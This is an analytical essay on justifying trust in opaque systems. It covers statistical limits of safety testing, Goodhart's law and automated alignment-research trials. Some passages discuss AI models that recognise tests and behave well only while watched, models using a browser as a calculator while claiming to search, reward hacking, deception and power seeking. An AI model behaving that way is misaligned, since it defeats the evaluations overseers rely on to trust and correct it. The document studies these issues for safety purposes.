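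In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a good machine than if a bad machine produced it by luck.

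On Goldman's original theory, a belief is justified if the process behind it is in fact reliable, even if nobody can show that it is. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists do have to defend their methods, and they name four sources of evidence:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
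- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. One team compared a simulation of an epidemic among individual Italians with another that divided the population into small areas linked by travel.
- *A history of successes and failures* with similar methods.
- *Expert knowledge*, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak evidence when it stands alone.

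In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of *reliability indicator*. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates and how well the algorithm handles a new kind of data. The second is how well the algorithm embodies established scientific concepts, theories and causal knowledge. The third is social and consists of debate, replication, and acceptance or rejection by the people with a stake in the result.

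On this view, transparency is unnecessary because these indicators all lie outside the algorithm. People trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can challenge what they report. Durán also thinks transparency can fail to justify anything. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, and it scored about 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had evidently found a real pattern in the photographs. Someone could list every facial feature the network used and still have no reason to think a stranger with those features was a criminal. Citing the network's own workings as proof of its verdict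 would be circular.

This is a strong argument against asking for transparency and nothing else. It offers much less support for a purely empirical search, because Durán rejects Wu and Zhang's network despite its excellent score, on the grounds that it had no connection with anything psychologists, lawyers or sociologists know about crime. Under computational reliabilism, the algorithm can be opaque, but the people using it should have background knowledge that ties its output to the world. A training method that tops a leaderboard for honesty has technical performance in its favour but little of the second type of indicator, since there is not yet much science of deception in language models to draw on.

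A system may also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in hospitals in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. According to Durán, such a system can be reliable in only one place because it reflects the habits and assumptions of the people who built it.

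### Past success and working instruments

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone cannot justify trusting a neural network. He calls this kind of justification "brute inductive". Developers usually test a network on new examples from the same source as its training data. Many different networks can do equally well on that test but behave differently once people use them, and the test cannot show which of them a developer has. In some subjects, extreme cases are also common enough to matter but too varied for any test set to cover.

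Scientists have reasons to trust their instruments beyond a good track record. In a Geiger counter, a radioactive particle passing through gas under high voltage frees an electron, which frees more electrons until the device can detect a current. Users do not always need to know such details. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before the concept of pH existed. According to Duede, they did need a good reason to think that a steady physical process linked the instrument to what it measured, and experiments to find the limits within which the instrument worked. Computer simulations are different because their designers choose each procedure and can defend it from known mathematics.

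Duede argues that no physical process ties a neural network's output to the world in the way heat ties the height of mercury in a thermometer to the temperature, and that nobody chose or can state the rules the network has learned. He still believes scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, and expects the justification to come partly from experiments on the networks themselves.

Lithium is much more like litmus than like a neural network. Nobody can fully explain how it works, but it acts through a steady physical process that is much the same from one patient to another. A trained network with fixed settings is also steady, in that it always gives the same output for the same input, but users rarely give it exactly the same input. They need to know which new inputs it will treat like the old ones, and they cannot learn that from a long record of correct answers.

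### When mistakes are costly

Humphreys later raised a problem for any theory that bases trust on how often an algorithm is right. A system could be right almost every time and still make a rare error so bad that people should stop trusting it. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds after its first launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. The software tried to store a figure for the rocket's sideways speed as a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than

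2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767

Ariane 4 had never flown fast enough horizontally to exceed the limit on a number its software stored, but Ariane 5 did. The software's good record came from a different rocket. An engineer who knew how the program stored the number and how the new rocket would fly could have predicted the failure.

Durán replies that people should first find out whether a serious error is random or systematic by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, and they can keep trusting the algorithm. If it recurs, they should look for the reliability indicator that was missing or wrong. He also suggests stating the conditions under which an algorithm is reliable, so that a face recogniser that works on bare faces is not assumed to work on people in surgical masks. These rules are sensible for a system that can fail more than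 once. But somebody has to know beforehand which changes in conditions matter, and for Ariane 5 that knowledge would have come from understanding the software.

How much evidence people need also depends on what a mistake would cost. Philosophers call this problem *inductive risk*, and Richard Rudner gave a well-known argument about it in 1953. Scientists can never be certain of a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that decision depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a benefit B if the claim is true and a loss C if it is false, and that p is the probability that it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

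(1 − p) × B > p × C, which means p < B / (B + C)

If the loss from failure is nine times the benefit from success, relying on a method is worthwhile on average only if p, the probability of failure, is below one in ten. If the loss is a million times the benefit, p must be below about one in a million. But waiting for an explanation also means going without the benefit. Psychiatrists who refused to prescribe lithium until someone explained how it worked would have left many patients to relapse.

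Emily Sullivan uses this idea to qualify her earlier defence of opaque models. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that when the stakes are higher, researchers need both more outside evidence connecting the model to the world and better evidence about how the model reaches its answers. A network that reads handwritten numbers needs little of either, but the network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs needs a great deal of both, because people have long used theories about faces and character to justify persecution. Its makers found that it relied on grooming by mapping which parts of the images most affected its answers. If a more trustworthy way of inspecting a model needs more computing power, Sullivan thinks researchers should still use it when the stakes are high.

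Sullivan discusses when a model can explain something and sets aside the question of when to use one. Schmidt and Blatt take up that question in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (*Minds and Machines*, 2026). They accept the basic idea of Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism but think it puts too much emphasis on the machine and too little on the person who believes the machine's results.

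Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that helps police explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen reads "door, 100%", a new user may feel certain there is a door, while an engineer who knows the system's weaknesses will look again, so the same output leads to beliefs of different reliability. The robot also maps radiation, but its developers designed this feature for radiation from solid objects. An officer who does not know this could walk into a contaminated room that looks safe on the map. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want to judge the reliability of the person and machine together, and to require a higher rate of true beliefs when the stakes are higher.

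Most users cannot make that judgement themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt would give the job to independent certifiers. The certifiers would need a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts and design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt agree with Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, that nobody can judge a system's reliability without knowing something about its internals. Schmidt and Blatt think people often don't need a full explanation, but do need some idea of where errors might come from.

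An automated search could supply part of a construction model. Chen and colleagues' agents left code and a written description for every method, so a certifier could at least see what each one did. The section on foreseeable problems would be harder to write, because no one had tested the agents' explanations of why the methods worked.

### When reliance without explanation is reasonable

Lithium, ether and the better uses of opaque computers suggest that people can reasonably rely on something they cannot explain under these conditions:

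1. They will use it in conditions like those of the tests, and they have some reason besides the scores to think the conditions are alike.
2. It behaves in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
3. The tests measured the outcome that people care about, as the lithium trial counted relapses.
4. Users can limit the harm that a single failure does.
5. Somebody will notice a failure soon enough to stop or reverse it.
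6. The evidence is strong enough for the cost of a mistake, after allowing for the cost of going without.

Premise 3 is therefore too strong. When these conditions hold, a record of reliability can justify a claim about new cases, and the only understanding required may be a reason to think that new cases will resemble past ones. A system that answers questions about household appliances could meet all six conditions. Its users ask much the same questions from month to month, and they soon discover when an answer is wrong.

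A highly capable AI agent might break nearly all of them. It could meet situations that no test resembled, partly because its own abilities would open up new ones. Developers would rely on proxies for the outcome they care about. An agent with access to money or other computers could do great damage in a single failure, possibly before anyone noticed or in a way that nobody could undo. The harm could be so great that any feasible number of tests would provide far less evidence than required.

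The second condition has no parallel in medicine. Lithium cannot detect that it is being tested, but a sufficiently capable model might, and it might behave well only during the test. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this, because the model would pass them too. Developers would need other evidence that the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested, such as knowledge of the internal processes that produce its behaviour.

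## How much safety testing alone can establish

If a model can recognise a test and behave well only during it, its test results mean little. Most systems can't do this, but even for them a perfect test record leaves room for a surprising number of failures, and statisticians can calculate how many.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

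(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of passing 300 tests, or about 5%. Someone who sees 300 clean tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because a worse system would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. To find the general rule, set the chance of a clean record to 0.05 and take natural logarithms. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

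n × p ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, which gives p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. Under this rule, if a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct might therefore still cut one in every 33. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

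By the same rule, 100,000 clean tests of an AI model put its failure rate below 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion uses would still bring 30,000 failures. The model may be far better, or even perfect, but the tests cannot show it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while widely used models handle billions a day. Without other evidence, developers need 3N clean tests to be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in N uses, which means testing the system three times as much as people will use it.

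Small benchmarks are good at ruling out common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends them against critics who consider them almost worthless. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. A model is about 14 times as likely to refuse them all if its harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely to do so at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a perfect score barely helps distinguish those two rates. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

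Developers can also estimate how likely each question is to draw out a harmful answer, instead of only recording whether it did. Jones and colleagues did this even for questions the model usually refused. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew, so they could project it to much larger numbers. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as warnings, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a guarantee. The method also assumes that the later questions come from the same source as the ones tested.

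The calculation is different for an agent that can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) imagine a dangerous four-step task and an agent that has failed all ten tests of each step. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in use while its chance of finishing the task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The 40 test results allow at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed.

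### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

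In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average such a system fails once in

10 hours / 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours

or about 1.14 million years. Testing several copies at once divides the time by the number of copies.

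| Copies on test | Expected time until one fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would be too little evidence for a firm conclusion. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence would require testing for three times as long without a failure, or about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Developers do not usually test a program and leave it alone, however. They find a bug, fix it and test again, so the program improves as they go. Butler and Finelli examined whether this could save enough time, using data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed six bugs from a program one at a time. Its chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight system that takes ten inputs a second would need to reach

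10⁻⁹ / 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input

If the program kept improving at the same rate, it would reach the target after 23 repairs. But a program fails less often as it improves, so testers have to wait longer to find each new bug, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. By its 40th failure, testers had run it for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure, and by its 130th, for 70 times that average. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which testing alone can rule out only after a long run of the repaired program. This is a bigger problem with neural networks, because retraining a model to remove one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere. Strictly speaking, the clean record from before the repair is for a different model.

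### Why several versions may fail together

Engineers have also tried to build one very reliable system out of several less reliable ones. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If different versions of a program failed independently, testers could establish a failure rate of one in a million for each and multiply the rates to estimate how often all of them would fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in a well-known experiment. They ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

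Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 4 million. They actually fail together on one in 4,000, even though the teams never communicated.

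Measuring how often versions of a program fail together would take as much testing as measuring the reliability of a single program. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. Developers who put several safety checks on an AI model face the same difficulty if the checks tend to miss the same cases.

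### What testers believed before the test

People who test a system usually know something about it already. Littlewood and Strigini take this into account with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a probability based on existing knowledge and revises it as results come in. For an observer who starts with almost no knowledge, they find that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing has a chance of

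t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of lasting another t hours. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million.

A thousand hours of testing without a failure can leave an observer 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing only if the observer was almost that confident beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the test raises the observer's confidence from 46% to 50%.

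Such a strong initial belief needs a justification. One candidate is the record of the method that produced the system. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes in ten trials give a probability of 11/12 that the next trial will succeed, which is far too low for an aircraft. A safety margin, like the one in the boiler inspectors' pressure test, could also justify confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini think software rarely allows one, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress.

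This calculation partly supports premise 3. When a claim goes far beyond the tests, most of the confidence in it has to come from something other than the tests. An understanding of why the system works is one possible source, but the calculation does not show that it is the only one.

### When test and use have to match

Premise 1 left open what makes conditions "like" those already measured. The 3/n rule requires testers to draw their cases from the same distribution as real use, with every kind of case turning up in the same proportion. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the two distributions must be identical, not merely similar.

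Some critical programs enter a hidden maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs, and then stop doing their normal job. If that combination is missing from a program's records but occurs now and then in a new installation, the program will keep failing there, although the old and new conditions differ in only one respect. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

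OpenAI has made one of the most serious attempts to test a language model under realistic conditions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between users and an older model, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the researchers made the same measurements on the new model's real conversations and compared the results.

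OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method also gave the models little sign that they were being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the cases in some traditional benchmarks.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real service, and estimated that with a perfect copy of the service their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can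 improve the copy, which is encouraging, but the team made the larger error even though it had OpenAI's data and already knew to look for this behaviour.

The limit of 3/n also holds only if testers recognise every failure. If a grader misses one failure in ten, the limit rises only to about 3.3/n. But if the grader never recognises a certain kind of lie, the tests set no limit on how often the model tells lies of that kind.

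### Systems that people can test faster than they use them

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly, they can squeeze centuries of use into a short test. For a required failure probability P per mission, the expected test time is

time per test × inputs per mission / P

With a tenth of a second per test and the same one in a billion standard, the results are as follows.

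| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

An emergency shutdown system that acts only a few times in its life might qualify for the exception. Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers also need time to check the answers. They do not expect the exception to help with flight control.

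Computers have since become much faster. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test of a control algorithm that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine could try all 134 million possible inputs of a small program within a day. Checking the answers took most of the time; the program alone could have run about a million cases per second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, agree that very extensive testing is now feasible. They think confidence is then limited mainly by doubts about the test software and the checking of answers.

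AI models share some features of this exception. A model that answers separate questions can start each conversation afresh, so developers can run thousands of copies at once. To show that an assistant for household appliances deceives its users in fewer than one conversation in a million, they would need 3 million conversations with no deception. If each costs one cent to run and check, the test would cost $30,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford.

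But the exception applies only to systems that can be tested quickly and are used slowly, and popular AI models are used at a very high rate. The cheap computing that lets developers run a billion tests also lets customers hold a billion conversations, so to keep up with the 3N rule, developers would have to keep testing the model more than everyone else uses it. Parallel testing is therefore most valuable for failures that society can tolerate at a low rate, or for a model that makes a small number of important decisions.

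The tests also have to be independent. If a program produces 100,000 questions by rewording 500 scenarios 200 times each, and the model treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, the developers have only 500 independent tests. The limit is then 3/500, or 0.6%, instead of 0.003%.

Agents that work for a long time fit the exception least well. If one run takes a day, 3 million runs would keep 10,000 copies busy for 300 days. The agents also need a realistic environment, and testing them on real websites and files would be dangerous. OpenAI had another language model imitate a coding agent's tools. Given enough background information, the model imitated them so well that a judge comparing real and simulated runs did hardly better than chance at telling them apart. Developers can probably test everyday agent work on a large scale this way. But they cannot replay situations that have never arisen,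 and OpenAI does not expect its simulations of ordinary chat to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

So far the tests have covered a single system that someone had already chosen. An automated search picks the highest-scoring system from many, which makes the winning score misleading.

Every score contains some luck. If a model answers m questions and gets a proportion s right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the luck, is

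√(s(1 − s) / m)

For a model that gets 70% of about 230 questions right, the standard error is 3 percentage points. If a search tries 150 methods that all have a true score of 70%, some will score 67% and others 73%, and the leaderboard will rank the luckiest one first. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 150 scores will on average be 2.65 standard errors above the true score. The top method will therefore score about 78%, which is 8 points too high.

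| Equally good methods tried | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 150 | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 9.7 points |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of methods, so trying seven times as many adds less than 2 points. Using four times as many questions halves both the standard error and the overstatement. The overstatement is also smaller if all the methods are tested on the same questions and their scores tend to be too high or too low together.

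In a real search, some methods are better than others, so the winner's score reflects both merit and luck. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and luck still adds variation with a standard deviation of 3. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, so the winner leads the average by about 13. Luck accounts for 9/25 of that lead, or nearly 5 points, and the other 8 reflect a real difference in quality. Choosing by score therefore finds better methods but exaggerates how much better they are.

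Choosing also weakens the 3/n rule. If 150 methods each have a true failure rate of 1%, and each faces 300 tests, about seven of them will pass every test by luck. A developer who picked one of those seven and applied the rule would be claiming 95% confidence in something false. The usual correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 150 methods, which gives

−ln(0.05 / 150) / n ≈ 8/n

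This is a modest penalty for choosing from 150 candidates, but it only holds if the developers settled on the candidates before they saw any results.

### Using the same test again and again

An automated search uses the scores of earlier methods to choose new ones, so it can end up fitting the peculiarities of a particular test. In an extreme case, a program with no information about a subject could answer 1,000 true-or-false questions at random and get about half of them right. It could then change one answer at a time, keeping each change that raises its score and reversing each one that lowers it. After 1,000 such trials it would have a perfect score, which would be no evidence of how it would do on another question.

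A search for training methods cannot set each answer directly, so it adapts to those questions more slowly, but it can still end up favouring methods that suit them. No simple correction like 8/n accounts for this, because nobody can say in advance which methods the search would have tried if the scores had been different. Rerunning a test after fixing the failures it revealed has a similar effect, since a clean result may show only that the developers fixed those particular cases.

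Developers also choose by results when they stop testing because the results look good. If they calculate an ordinary confidence limit after every test and stop as soon as it looks good enough, they will stop too early more often than the stated 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a solution for one important quantity, the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

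Li and colleagues start from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, which ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of sightings. If 10,000 sessions with an AI agent reveal 20 kinds of failure, and five of these occurred only once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 5/10,000, or one in 2,000. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developers check it and whenever they decide to stop testing.

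### What a fresh test can and cannot correct

The simplest remedy for both selection and reuse is a fresh held-out test. Luck on the old questions does not carry over to new ones, so in the example of 150 equal methods, the winner's average score falls from 78% to 70%. The new test also lacks the peculiarities that the search exploited in the old one. The 3/n rule applies again, provided the developers use the new test only once and accept the result.

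However, new questions from the same source have the same gaps as the old ones. Suppose a proportion q of real use consists of situations that the source never produces, such as conversations that last for days. Nothing in the record limits how often the model fails in those situations, so the most that n clean tests can establish about its overall failure rate is

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

With 100,000 tests and a q of one in 1,000, this comes to about 0.00103, or roughly a million failures in a billion uses, compared with the earlier 30,000. Nearly all of it comes from q, so another million tests of the same kind would make almost no difference. The model is unlikely to fail every time it encounters something new, but assuming a lower failure rate for those cases requires evidence other than these tests.

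Developers can get some evidence that a method carries over by testing it successfully in new kinds of situation, for example on a benchmark that someone else wrote for a different purpose. But each kind of situation counts as roughly one trial when predicting whether the method will carry over again, however many questions it contains. The formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods gives a 4/5 chance of success in the next new kind of situation after three successes out of three. To reach 99.9%, a method would need 998 successes in a row, in kinds of situation that the developers picked without knowing how it would do.

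## What search by score has found: evolved devices and automated alignment research

A winning score is easier to trust to hold in new conditions when people know something about the winner besides its score. Two electronic devices show how much this matters. Engineers designed both by artificial evolution, in which a computer tests random designs, makes altered copies of those that score well, and repeats this for many generations.

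### A circuit and an antenna

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that distinguishes a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Thompson evolved it on a reconfigurable chip, using a grid of 100 small cells whose functions and connections depend on a string of 1,800 bits. His program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, fed the circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, and calculated a score from the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining and randomly altering high-scoring strings. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took more than two weeks.

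From about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no fault in the output, though many people had thought the task impossible. Each cell responds within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts 200,000 times as long. The circuit had no clock to time it with.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson used a program that held the output of one cell at a time constant and left it that way if the circuit still performed as well. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when he held their outputs constant, and for one cell it worked much worse. Thompson could only suggest possible mechanisms, such as interaction through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells.

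Anyone could copy the 1,800 bits to another chip of the same model. But the makers had designed the chip so that users could ignore such stray effects, and had little reason to keep them consistent across chips. The scores all came from one corner of one chip, so an engineer could not tell from them whether the copy would work.

In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) used the same kind of search to design a radio antenna for three small satellites, which NASA launched in March 2006. They ran two evolutionary programs that represented the antenna's shape in different ways, and had the best antenna from each built and tested. Both outperformed one that the mission's antenna contractor had designed by hand. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, the mission's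 requirements changed while engineers were testing the antennas for flight. The team adjusted the search and ran it again, and SpaceNews reported that the redesign took less than a month.

This search was as blind as Thompson's, and nobody had to explain why it produced a particular shape. But physicists know how a wire's shape determines the radio waves it emits. Engineers can use Maxwell's equations to calculate an antenna's signal in directions and at frequencies that the search never scored, and they can check the calculation by measuring the real antenna on the ground. The antenna therefore satisfied premise 3 through an understanding of radio that was more than a century old and did not come from the search.

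### Goodhart's law

The antenna's designers could score almost exactly what they wanted, which was a good signal in the right directions. Most searches have to score a proxy instead, and searching for high scores can make the proxy less informative about the real goal. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases in which the results of machine learning or automated search surprised the researchers. In one, Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave of its own, at 25,000 cycles per second. Their score gave credit for producing any signal, for the right frequency, and for steadiness over a two-millisecond sample. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating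 rapidly. The search had produced a radio receiver that was amplifying waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

A two-millisecond sample is a reasonable check on a circuit that an engineer has built as an oscillator, because few such circuits would pass for some other reason. It is a much weaker check on the winner of a search through circuits of every kind, because any circuit that passes can win, and radios may be easier to find than oscillators. Similarly, a safety benchmark might be a fair measure of honesty in models that nobody has trained to do well on it, but become a poor one after a team of agents has spent two days trying to raise the score.

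### Learning from a weaker teacher

Anthropic published two large trials of automated alignment research in 2026. In the earlier one, from April, Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem that represents the future challenge of training an AI more capable than the people training it. A small model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) stood in for the people. For each pair of chatbot replies, it labelled the one it predicted users would prefer, and it was often wrong. The agents had to use these labels to train a model with four billion parameters to judge replies more accurately than the small model did.

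The score, which Wen and colleagues call the performance gap recovered, is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy that the stronger model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that recovers 0.23 of the gap is right 64.6% of the time, and one that recovers 0.97 is right 79.4% of the time.

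In Anthropic's study, two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

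The agents used scores on the test to guide their search for 800 combined hours, so the winning method would recover less than 0.97 of the gap on fresh questions. Results on other tasks are more informative. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics, where the model had to judge whether an answer was correct, and 0.47 on computer code, which is still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

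Even a test with new questions can fail to detect overfitting. Wen and colleagues set aside harder questions in mathematics and code to check for it, but some methods that relied on quirks of the data sets also did well on the harder questions, which shared those quirks. They recommend testing methods on entirely new data sets instead.

### Why the production trial gained nothing

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The result improved by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 in the chat experiment.

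The method treats the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. A program first asks the stronger model, before any training, which reply it prefers, wording the question in several ways and presenting the replies in both orders. It then estimates how often the teacher is right about pairs of that kind, and combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. Suppose the stronger model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the teacher, which is right about 60% of such pairs, chooses B. The odds in favour of A are

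(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.56

or about 61%, so the program favours A despite the teacher's label. It trains the stronger model on the corrected labels, uses the trained model's improved opinions to correct them again, and repeats this once more.

If the stronger model had given A only a 52% chance, the odds for A would have been (0.52 / 0.48) × (0.4 / 0.6), or 0.72, and the teacher's label would have stood. Wen and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4's preferences between the two replies were similarly too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it to answer with a single letter, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced stronger preferences.

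A single trial of one method is weak evidence about the others, but it does show what kind of knowledge would have helped. Anyone who understood the method could have measured the strength of the model's preferences first and predicted a poor result. Wen and colleagues explained the result afterwards, as they did for the method that failed on code. A safety guarantee would depend on predicting failures, which is harder than explaining them in hindsight.

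### Ten failures in small models

The second trial, from August, supplied the deception search described at the start. Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure separately for ten kinds of alignment failure, each in an open model with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, they report how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the winning method closed. They also tested each winning method on a benchmark the agents had never seen and used it to train a larger model.

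| Failure | Gap closed | Held-out test | Size of larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (pursuing a proxy against the user's intent) | 96% | Choices in text adventure games | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) | 79% | An agent that uses tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of disguise | 1.8 times |
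| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people, with new occupations | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | European data-protection cases | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen text adventure games | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources | 2.7 times |
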